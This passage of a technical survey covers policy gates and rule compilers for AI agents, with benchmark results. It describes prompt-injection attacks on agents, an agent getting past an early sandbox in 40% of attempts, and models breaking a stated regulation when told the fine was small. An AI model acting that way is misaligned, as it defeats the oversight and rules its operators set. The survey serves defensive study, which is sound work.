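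The authority to declare an emergency also has to stay outside the agent. In this framework, the agent's controller sets the mode. If the model could set it, a planted email marked "urgent" would be enough to make it put speed ahead of the rules. Even in a real emergency, minimising time first means that any number of ordinary violations can be justified if they save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan suggest another mode that is usually better, in which the controller fixes the latest acceptable finishing time and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest penalty that meets it.

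## Turning written policies into rules and checking them before use

So far a person has written every formula for the records office, which is slow work. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an experienced coder can encode four or five pages of law a day. Organisations with long policies therefore ask a language model to draft the rules, and then have to find its mistakes before a gate enforces the rules.

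### One clause from English to a rule in force

τ²-bench, the customer-service test, includes a retail policy for an online shop. One clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of each conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' compiler, turns this clause into a rule in four passes.

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and notes the section each one came from.
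2. EXTRACT asks a language model for candidate rules. The model fills in "block when …" with a condition from a fixed vocabulary and names the tools to block. Here it proposed blocking every tool while the customer is not authenticated.
3. RESOLVE compares the candidate with the shop's list of tools. Only find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip can authenticate a customer, and the candidate blocks both, so nobody could ever log in. RESOLVE removes these two tools from the rule.
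4. MATERIALIZE writes out the finished rule with the policy sentence behind it and logs the repair.

The rule in force covers ten tools:

```
RET-AUTO-FBD-04
block while:  user_not_authenticated
tools:        get_user_details, get_order_details,
              cancel_pending_order, and seven others
```

The "or" in the clause is not a problem, because either lookup ends the block. When the gate rejects a call, it returns the rule's identifier and policy sentence to the agent, which can then try something else.

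Only EXTRACT uses a language model. It runs five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce. NOMOS uses a fixed vocabulary because free-form drafts sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the case the policy permits. Someone has to prepare this vocabulary first. It has 34 conditions for three domains. Each condition has code that evaluates it, a list of the tools that can change it, and a list of the arguments it reads. These lists let RESOLVE find the login problem without a solver or a second model.

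NOMOS favors writing confirmations and approvals as requirements, which block a tool call until they are met, because a ban lets the call through when the fact its condition depends on is missing.

### Defects in drafted rules

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies with Gemma 4 26B, an open model that an office could run on its own computers. The model produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop, counting duplicates. RESOLVE repaired or rejected these:

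| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would end the block | The login rule | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for a read-only call | Asking the customer's approval to look up a flight | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument the tool lacks | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something no tool can bring about | A login condition for the airline, which has no login tool | 5 | 0 |
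| Covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After NOMOS had also dropped minority candidates and merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Every tool named in the candidates existed, so a quick read-through would probably have missed most of these defects.

To test the checks' effect, the researchers generated a new set of candidate rules and compiled it with the checks turned off. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A stronger model still produced six candidates that read a missing argument, and one of its finished rules would have refused every airline call.

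Some faulty rules block nothing. In the workplace-chat part of AgentDojo, the collection of planted-instruction attacks, the compiler wrote a ban on unknown recipients but applied it to tools without a "recipient" argument. The ban never took effect, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. An added check replaced the condition with a broader one, "the user did not name this target", which stopped all 15. But success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, compared with 90.5% without a gate. Many of these tasks involve messaging people or opening links that the agent finds by reading, and the rule can't distinguish these people and links from ones supplied by an attacker.

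RESOLVE checks each rule separately for deadlocks, so it misses deadlocks between rules. Suppose the office blocks export_file until the agent has notified the officer, and blocks notify_officer until the agent has exported the file. Each rule passes the check, but the agent can never use either tool. Yu and colleagues built a pair like this, and it loaded without an error. A short program can find such deadlocks. It starts with the set of tools that no rule blocks, adds every tool that the agent can unblock using tools already in the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The agent can never use any tool left out of the set.

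### Replaying the rules over old traces

A rule can work mechanically and still misstate the policy it came from. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. RESOLVE did not flag the error.

Yu and colleagues then replayed the rules over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. In the runs where the agent had completed its task, the ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to resume_line, the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. The mistake was therefore in applying the condition to payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection.

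The replay flags any pairing that refuses at least 90% of such calls. It flagged none in the airline and retail rules, though the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings. Most refusals of this kind occurred because the agent had made several changes after a single "yes", while NOMOS requires a new confirmation for each change. One airline tool never appeared in a successful run, so the replay could not assess it.

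A replay is hard to interpret without examples of compliant behaviour. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* compiled an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. On ordinary tasks with the benchmark's original tools, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to write a record. The paper presents such figures as evidence of wider coverage than an earlier hand-coded system, which enforced only 23 of the 88 rules. But the results would look the same if the rules blocked every write, including compliant ones. Rules about restating the patient's identity and obtaining confirmation fired most often, 416 times each. A few recordings in which the agent did both would show whether the rules allow a compliant write.

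### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues measured violations with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, to avoid using the gate to evaluate itself.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a clause | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
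| Runs completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed more tasks. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, a statistically significant gain. Retail success did not change significantly. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, the violation rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail, and the retail gain in compliant runs almost disappears. The same airline rules reduced the violation rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 86.9% to 7.1%, though it made only 28 changes with the gate.

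Many of the remaining violations came from clauses the compiler had missed. It drew candidates from 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. Two retail clauses that it never encoded, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself, account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. The hand-written rules had also originally missed both clauses. After an audit found the omission and the researchers added the clauses, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

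A compiler should list any policy rules it could not translate. *VIGIL* (2026) prompts the model to output "Unsupported" for any rule that it can't tie to the available actions and terms. This gives a person a list of rules to deal with, but the list won't include any the model never noticed.

The airline results also include a rule that passed every check but was wrong. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on calling update_reservation_flights for basic economy bookings. But the same tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows for these bookings, so the gate refused legitimate upgrades. The hand-written rules made the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found the error when they had a language model review refused calls against the full policy.

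### How closely drafts match an expert's

Horner and colleagues compared draft rules directly with an expert's version. They translated 22 passages on complaint handling from an Australian telecoms code into defeasible deontic logic, the ranked-rule language used earlier for the office's export ban. A draft rule counted as a full match if it had the same conclusion and conditions as one of the expert's 52 rules.

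| Method | Rules drafted | Full matches | Share of draft that matched | Share of expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

In this comparison, the models' output never mixed up obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and most errors concerned the conditions. For example, the code lets a supplier close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after certain steps. One draft included all four permissions to close a complaint but omitted the general prohibition, so a supplier who met none of the conditions would still have had weak permission to close it.

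Some drafts joined conditions with "and" where the text had "or". To prevent this, the prompt included an instruction to write a separate rule for each alternative. That is the usual translation, but it leaves the gap described earlier for an agent that knows one of the conditions holds but not which. The models also invented conditions such as "the supplier has complied with clause (c)" and never used them when formalising clause (c) itself. A rule that depends on such a condition can't fire, and a check like RESOLVE's could detect this.

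These models are old, and current ones probably do better. A draft also loses points for including valid rules that the expert left out. But a higher score would only mean a closer match to one expert's rules. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of a copyright act. Only 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

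### Generated tests and proved contracts

A model can also write tests for its own rules. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and others that rewrites each tool's guard code until it passes tests derived from model-written examples of compliance and violation. If the model misreads a clause when writing the code, it may make the same mistake in the tests. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) addresses part of this problem by running its test calls in working environments. People reviewed the tests for 254 scenarios, which are separate from the 698 used to train a guard.

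Test generators also have to treat "or" differently in prohibitions and duties. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) splits "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" into two bans before generating tests. This is correct for a prohibition, because O(¬(x ∨ y)) is equivalent to O(¬x) ∧ O(¬y). If a generator split the duty "mail the copy or export it" in the same way, its tests would require both actions, when either one is enough.

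Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, whereas a proof covers all of them. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a policy as a Python function together with a contract, which specifies what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. For the export ban, the contract might be:

```
before:  personal and approved are each true or false
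code:    verdict = decide(personal, approved)
after:   if personal and not approved, verdict is "deny"
```

VeriGuard first asks the user about ambiguities, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and corrects the code until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every input. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

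A function that always returns "deny" satisfies the contract above, so the author must also state when the verdict has to be "allow". Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users checking that the constraints express what they want. The proof also covers only the function. While the agent is running, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in "personal" and "approved". If the model wrongly reports an approval, the proved function will allow the export.

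On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. Using a second model to judge each action instead also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof step, so the benchmark does not measure what the proof adds.

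### Comparing a Cedar policy with an approved target

When two policies differ, Cedar's analysis tool produces a request that they treat differently. The comparison needs a second policy that people trust, which is difficult to get. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds one from small pieces. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album online. Band members may download tracks, "the producer may also download any track", and nobody may download a track under embargo.

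For each type of request, AutoCedar calculates "floors", the requests the final policy must allow, and a "ceiling", all the requests it may allow. For example, the floor for band members covers tracks that are not under embargo, and the ceiling for downloads adds the producer but still excludes embargoed tracks. A language model writes the final policy, and Cedar's tool checks it against the floors and the ceiling, so a policy that denies every request fails because it doesn't meet the floors.

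Before this, a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves a Cedar condition for each sentence and the reading of any ambiguous sentence. For example, the word "also" could mean that the producer is another person who may download, or that only a band member who is the producer may do so. If the text doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks, so someone has to settle this question of silence before any rule exists.

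On 200 tasks with a reference policy, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a separate test with 316 requests based on three requirements documents, AutoCedar decided 268 correctly, compared with 109 for direct generation.

The most dangerous mistakes are made in the data description, before any condition is written. If the description records a user's role only as "band member", without saying which band, a member of any band can download the album. Later checks use the same description, so they cannot detect the problem. Rule 1 of the records office has the same weakness. If "handles the case" becomes the role "case handler", every case handler can have the agent read every case.

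*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also searches for counterexamples before deployment. It reduces each situation to a fixed set of fields, each with a limited number of values, such as whether a tool is permitted and where an argument came from. The solver Z3 then looks for a combination of values for which the policy's decision violates a stated security requirement. If it finds none, no such combination exists. While the agent is running, however, a language model fills in some of the fields, and the search can't check whether those values are correct.

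### Proving that no trace reaches a bad state

A policy can decide each request sensibly and still allow a harmful sequence of requests. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of whole traces for agents that run shell commands. It expresses the policy in the language of the proof checker Lean.

Like Agenra, Tether tracks data with sensitivity labels. Each file and the agent itself have a label, and the levels rise from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. When a file is copied, the copy gets the same label. The agent may therefore upload a public report, but if it copies a sensitive inventory over that report, it may no longer run the same upload command.

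The author of a policy describes a bad state, and Tether looks for a proof that no allowed sequence of actions reaches it. For the bad state "the agent holds Secret data", the argument is short:

1. At the start, the agent's label is at most Sensitive.
2. Of Tether's eleven types of action, only reading a file and receiving data from the network can raise the agent's label.
3. The policy denies both if the source is Secret, so an allowed action never raises the label above Sensitive.
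4. By induction, the label is at most Sensitive after any number of allowed actions.

A language model writes the proof and Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false guarantee. If the model finds no proof, it looks for a trace that reaches the bad state. For the records office, the bad state could be personal data sent without the officer's approval to someone other than the person it concerns. The search should then find a short counterexample, read_record(17) followed by send_mail, which shows the gap in rule 2.

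Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties for a policy with 24 rules. They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Both figures cover only runs whose actions Tether can model, which excludes attacks such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The 4.7% may also understate the false-alarm rate, because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks.

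The proofs concern actions such as "read" and "copy", while the agent runs shell commands. A separate program runs each command in a sandbox and infers the actions from what the command does. An agent trying to get past an early version succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because of gaps in this program. After the researchers fixed the gaps, it succeeded in none. No proof about the policy could have revealed those gaps. Like other gates, Tether can't make the agent send the notice in rule 6.

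### What a passed check leaves open

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a full check would have to show that the written policy and the formal one give the same decision in every state the agent can reach. Ambiguous wording rules out testing this directly, and the written policy rarely gives words like "sensitive" the fixed meaning that the comparison requires. Each method therefore compares the rules with something more definite than the author's intention, and some errors in the office's rules would go undetected.

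| Check | What a pass establishes | An error that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| RESOLVE | Each rule can take effect, and some tool can meet its condition | A ban on mailing copies where the policy allows it |
| Replay | The rules rarely refuse calls in past successful runs | No rule for share_link, which is too new to appear in them |
| Generated tests | The rules give the answers the tests expect | A misreading shared by rule and test |
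| Contract proof | The code meets its contract for every input | A contract that mentions exports but not mail |
| Cedar comparison | The policy stays between its floors and ceilings for every request | "Case handler" recorded as a role |
| Tether | No allowed sequence of actions reaches the stated bad state | A gate that blocks everything |

The best remedy is to show the policy's owner specific cases and ask for the right answer to each. Someone at the airline could have said in a few seconds whether a basic economy passenger may pay for a better cabin, without reading a formula.

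### A checklist for conflict, silence and disjunction

The policy owner should write the expected answers to these tests before anyone runs the gate. The rules are the office's original six, with a default-deny gate and the grants needed for required actions.

1. **Conflict.** For every two rules with opposing conclusions, ask a solver whether both conditions can hold at once, and check the priorities for cycles. *Test:* record 17 has expired and is under a litigation hold, and the agent calls delete_record(17). The gate should block the call and log either the conflict or the priority that settled it. If it allows the call, it may be treating an unresolved duty to keep the record as permission to delete it.

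2. **Silence.** Propose a call to each tool that no rule mentions, and repeat the other tests with one fact missing each time. *Test:* the office has installed share_link, no rule mentions it, and the agent calls share_link(17). The gate should block the call. If it doesn't, either it allows calls by default or some grant is broader than its author realised.

3. **"Or" in a condition.** Find rules that lead to the same duty from different conditions, and give the engine only the disjunction of those conditions. *Test:* the agent knows that record 19 is a medical record or a court record, but not which. The list of duties should include encrypting its file. If it doesn't, the engine needs proof of one condition before it applies rule 3, or the database had nowhere to store the disjunction.

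4. **"Or" in an action.** For each choice, test every option alone, every option while another rule forbids it, and all the options together. *Test:* a person asks for a copy of their own record 20, which contains personal data, and the officer has not approved an export. The gate should block export_file(20) and allow the agent to mail the copy. In a second run, with an approval on file, it should allow either action but refuse the second once the agent has done the first, if the owner meant "or" to exclude both.

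A gate that blocks every call passes the first two tests but fails the fourth, so the office should run all the tests whenever it changes a rule, a tool or a database field.

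## Deciding whether a gate or the model itself applies the rules

The tests above assume that a gate applies the rules. The records office could instead give the rules to the model and rely on it to work out what they require before each call. The office could also divide the work, for example by letting a model judge whether a condition holds and leaving the rest to ordinary code. The best choice can differ from rule to rule. Code can look up in a database whether the officer has approved an export, but judging whether a notice explains the export properly requires reading the notice.

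### FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues built a gate called FORGE to run Datalog rules like the one quoted earlier. (They first circulated it as PCAS, short for "policy compiler for secure agentic systems".) While the agent runs, FORGE builds a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node. An edge leads from one event to a later one that may depend on it. When the agent proposes a call, FORGE

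1. holds the call until the graph includes everything that led to it,
2. collects facts about the call, the identity behind it and the events it depends on,
3. runs the Datalog rules over these facts, and
4. blocks the call if the rules yield Deny, runs it if they yield only Allow, and otherwise applies the default that the office has chosen.

The graph is most useful when several agents work at once. In one test, five agents assessed whether a type of drug was linked to a health problem. They could query official drug labels only after registering the request for approval, and each approval covered one session of one agent. FORGE follows the graph's edges back from a query, so an approval from another session doesn't count. When the rule was only in their prompts, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 final answers were still correct. Mean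 time per trial rose from 59 to 67 seconds because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

FORGE guarantees that a call never runs if the rules yield Deny for it, provided two conditions hold. Every relevant action must pass through FORGE before it takes effect, and the facts must correctly describe the events, dependencies and identities that the rules mention. Neither condition concerns the model, so the guarantee still holds after a change of model, a misunderstanding or a hostile instruction. The first condition fails if the agent's code can open a network connection that FORGE doesn't intercept.

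### Enforcement and task success

Palumbo and colleagues also translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into Datalog. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview four times on each task. The agents had the written policy in their prompts whether or not FORGE was used, so the comparison shows what a gate adds to a model that already has the rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no gate | Retail, FORGE |
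|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Tasks solved in all four trials | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Almost all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task and model combinations where FORGE blocked at least one call. Success in those combinations rose by 31.1 percentage points. FORGE explains each refusal, and the agent can often find a permitted route. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

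NOMOS, the compiler described in the previous section, also improved success on airline tasks while reducing violations. But both results come from a benchmark in which an agent fails a task if it makes a forbidden change, so correctly refusing such a change directly prevents a failure.

### What a gate refuses by mistake

AgentDojo shows the drawback more clearly, because its ordinary tasks involve no company policy. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases. In every condition below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

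| Condition | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Only tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules about where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The last two rows use the same engine, so the difference between them comes from the rules. The information-flow rules block any consequential call once untrusted content enters the agent's context. The other rules check whether the user asked for the effect and where the recipient or target came from, so the agent can act on a request after reading an outside document. Even so, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it could do without a gate. A newer model might recover from more of the refusals, but no model can complete a task if the rules forbid every way of doing it.

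### Facts missing from the trace

FORGE's second condition is often hard to meet. The five general approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues checked against recorded traces cover destructive actions, switching off protections, payments, exports and changes to settings. On AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. They also flagged 347 (71.8%) of the 483 harmful chains of calls in STAC. Four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 chains, so a better program would not change the result.

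At these rates, most alarms would be false wherever attacks are rare. If one run in a hundred were a successful attack, about 98 of every 100 alarms would be for harmless runs. In the banking runs, an extreme case, the rules flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, since a banking agent's job is to make payments. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking calls.

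The researchers attribute much of this imprecision to the recordings. None of the three collections they examined contains real timestamps or a structured record of how each action changed the system. Explicit approvals appear in only 6 STAC chains, 2 of the 571 R-Judge records, and none of the AgentDojo runs. The payee rule described earlier shows what one extra fact can add. The researchers could not test what approvals or times would add because 1,545 banking runs contained neither, and a more expressive language would not have helped.

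One proposal is to record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after. The software that runs the tools has this information when it makes the call, so recording it takes little extra work. An office should probably fix its log before comparing policy languages.

A better log would not help detect every kind of harm. On R-Judge, the same rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records, along with 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the harm there is in the content of the text, such as unsafe advice or a disclosure of private information. A program that checks only the structure of the trace cannot find it, but a model that reads the text might.

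### How well models apply explicit rules

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, assembled 6,232 tasks from US tax law, airline baggage policies, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each task supplies the rules, the facts and a question. The model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and an interpreter computes the answer. The table shows two models' accuracy on cases selected for difficulty:

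| Method | o3, tax owed | o3, baggage fee | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tax owed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, baggage fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33.5% | 37.8% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Prolog, no examples | 44.4% | 18.5% | 21.9% | 5.7% |
| Prolog, with worked examples | 15.2% | 90.8% | 21.6% | 85.8% |

The 44.4% was the best result of any model on the tax cases. Prolog alone did not help with baggage fees, so the large gains there must come from the worked examples. All the baggage cases use the same policy, so an example program probably gives the model much of a correct encoding. That resembles a gate, where someone encodes the rules once and checks them, and only the facts change from case to case.

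The models' mistakes varied by field. In the housing cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax cases the models often chose the right rule but encoded the wrong facts, and in baggage cases they mostly got the arithmetic wrong. Many of the faulty programs ran without errors but returned wrong answers, so a successful run is no evidence that the model encoded the rule correctly.

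These models date from 2025, and the cases are harder than most. The scores also depend heavily on the test setup. GPT-5.1 solved 15.9% of the hard tax cases when answering directly in this study and 54.3% of the same cases in a follow-up two months later.

That follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), puts the statute in a file and lets the model search it with ordinary command-line tools. With one set of agent software, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% on the tax cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, while the small open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. The paper concludes that searching helps frontier models and harms weaker open ones. But Qwen3.5-397B, which is also open, rose from 53% to 77%, above all three proprietary models. About a quarter of the open models' trials with this software ran past a ten-minute limit and were counted as wrong, so slowness may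 explain some of their apparent reasoning failures.

Newer models still have trouble finding the rules they need. *RuleWeaver* (2026) gave models 200 complex rules, of which five applied to each question. The best overall score among 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, was about 54%. The highest recall of relevant rules was 73%, and recall was lower when the rules came from different sources. A gate avoids this problem because its engine considers every rule for every call, though it can only apply rules that someone has written.

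### Words that sound like rules

The wording of a rule affects whether a model treats it as a rule. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether everyday sentences expressed obligations. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% after the researchers added words such as "must" or "ought to". Negated forms such as "must not" had the same effect. The added words also affected people's ratings, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

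Part of this is defensible, since "you must take an umbrella" has the form of an obligation even if nobody is bound by it. But the effect remained when the researchers asked whether the sentence required compliance in all cases. The opposite error, missing a real duty, is more dangerous for a policy. In a set of sentences about genuine duties, GPT-4o recognised an obligation in only 6% of those without a word like "must". It might therefore miss the duty in "medical files leave the office encrypted". Combining examples with explicit reasoning reduced the bias. These models are old, but it still takes little effort to use "must" in every duty and keep it out of advice.

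A model can also recognise a rule but weigh it against other aims. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. Suppliers with an environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt said that a regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the models complied every time. When the prompt also said that the fine was small and detection unlikely, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%.

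Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% between models. This range is harder to interpret because some prompts said that certification was not mandatory, so choosing a cheaper supplier under those prompts broke no rule. Still, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of more than 6,000 recorded violations, so they had rarely overlooked it. The size of a fine does not affect a gate's decisions unless someone writes it into a rule.

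### A model with a prover

A model can leave the inference to a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translate 103 short arguments into formulas, many of them about medical ethics. The prover Isabelle/HOL then looked for a proof. If it failed, the model received the failed step and revised its explanation, up to three times. The researchers compared four logics:

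- first-order logic, which has no operator for obligation,
- KD, the modal logic behind standard deontic logic,
- DDLE, which uses the ranking of possible worlds described earlier for duties after a violation, and
- DDL_CJ, one of Carmo and Jones's systems, which separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen now.

GPT-4o did best with KD, reaching a valid explanation in 78% of cases. KD has axiom D built in, while a model working in first-order logic has to add it. With first-order logic, GPT-4o made fewer syntax errors but also reached fewer valid explanations. It made more syntax errors with the two more expressive deontic logics.

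Each argument comes with its conclusion, and the model revises the explanation until the conclusion follows, so a high success rate here does not mean that the model reaches the right verdict. The prover checks the inference but cannot check whether a new premise is true. If an agent used this loop to show that it may export file 17, it could complete the proof by adding "the officer approved the export". Axiom D also makes KD a bad choice for the conflicting duties over record 17, however well the model writes its formulas.

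The prover is safer if the model can only propose statements and a person has to accept them. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments, works this way. A model turns a user's plain-English fact or rule into a formal statement, the user sees the exact statement before it takes effect, and a symbolic engine computes the consequences. The developers offer a model only after it has passed every test case on every repetition.

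### PolicyGuide

Some policies require a sequence of steps, many of which involve no risky tool call. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found in *POLICYGUIDE* that 54.0% of the requirements in τ²-bench's telecom policy concern the order of work, compared with 4.7% in the airline policy and 3.6% in the retail policy. A telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do, and then check the result. A gate that checks only changes to data can't stop the agent from skipping the diagnosis.

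PolicyGuide divides the work between models and code. Before use, GPT 5.4 turns the policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completing it. The researchers check the graph by hand. Then, after each message from the user,

1. a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and the tool results,
2. it starts from the stored position of each open request and moves along the graph as long as the conditions hold,
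3. at the first unmet step, it writes an instruction for the agent, and
4. ordinary code stores the new position and the list of tools now allowed.

The verifier accepts the customer's word for choices and consent, but requires tool results for facts such as eligibility. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks solved in all four trials was:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
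| No verifier | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| A model checks each call that changes data | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The retail gain is not statistically significant, but the telecom gain is large and shows why the order of steps matters. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent solved 25.0% alone, 32.5% with the graph in its own prompt, and 35.0% with a verifier that had only the written policy. It solved 67.5% with both the graph and the verifier. Two of the researchers also wrote separate rules about the order of steps. The share of runs that both solved the task and followed these rules rose from 17.5% to 56.2%.

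PolicyGuide gives advice and does not guarantee compliance. Kang and colleagues prove that a perfect verifier that can block actions always keeps an agent on the required path if and only if it checks before every possible first departure from that path. PolicyGuide does not meet this condition, because the agent can take several actions between two user messages. Its gate blocks the first unauthorised change after a message and then switches off until the next message, so an agent that ignores the advice can repeat the call. If the verifier fails, the conversation continues without it. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation.

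An office could keep PolicyGuide's verifier to check the order of steps and put a gate behind it, such as FORGE or AgenticRei's default-deny gate, to block forbidden calls every time. ContrAgent already combines blocking with messages about pending duties, but its contracts need conditions that ordinary code can test, whereas PolicyGuide's verifier can judge whether a customer has really agreed.

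### Duties that no rule lists

An agent can obey every written rule and still leave something dangerous behind. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to add a "remember me" option to a website's login. Its code passed the functional tests, but the server kept accepting sessions after they should have expired. To make the work safe, the agent still had to add the missing check.

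In tests of two agents on a secure-coding benchmark, Feng and colleagues found such omissions more often than forbidden actions. Among runs that produced working code, 56.9% of those with GLM-5.3 left a safety duty undone and 30.0% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. The exact split is uncertain because a language model assigned the labels and many omissions can also be described as forbidden actions. For example, "failed to add an expiry check" and "created sessions that never expire" describe the same code. Under either description, a gate could catch the problem only if someone had thought to write a rule for it.

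Models are not yet reliable at finding these duties either. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models 240 coding runs that two experienced engineers had reviewed. Half the runs contained undone duties, 339 in total. Of the 14 models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the most duties, 49.0%, but gave exactly the right list for only 9.2% of runs. The researchers' own guard model, trained on 40,000 synthetic examples, found 57.5% and gave the right list for 21.7%. When it advised an agent, the share of tasks completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Some of these duties are open to argument, since the engineers agreed on the full list in only 82.2% of cases before discussing their differences.

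The records office's rules have the same gap. If the agent decrypts a medical file to check a date and leaves the readable copy in a shared folder, it breaks none of the six rules. A model that reviews the run may notice the copy, and the office can then add a rule that the agent must delete temporary copies before the task ends. Ordinary software can then check every run for leftover copies.

### Dividing the work in the records office

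The office can now assign the work by asking where the facts come from and what a mistake would cost.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check the clerk's case, the officer's approval and any litigation hold | Gate | The facts are in registers that the agent can't change |
| Recognise personal data in an unlabelled file | Model, then gate | Someone has to read the text, but the ban should apply until a trusted source clears the file |
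| Decide whether a message asks for the sender's own record | Model, then gate | The wording needs interpretation; the gate can confirm the sender's identity |
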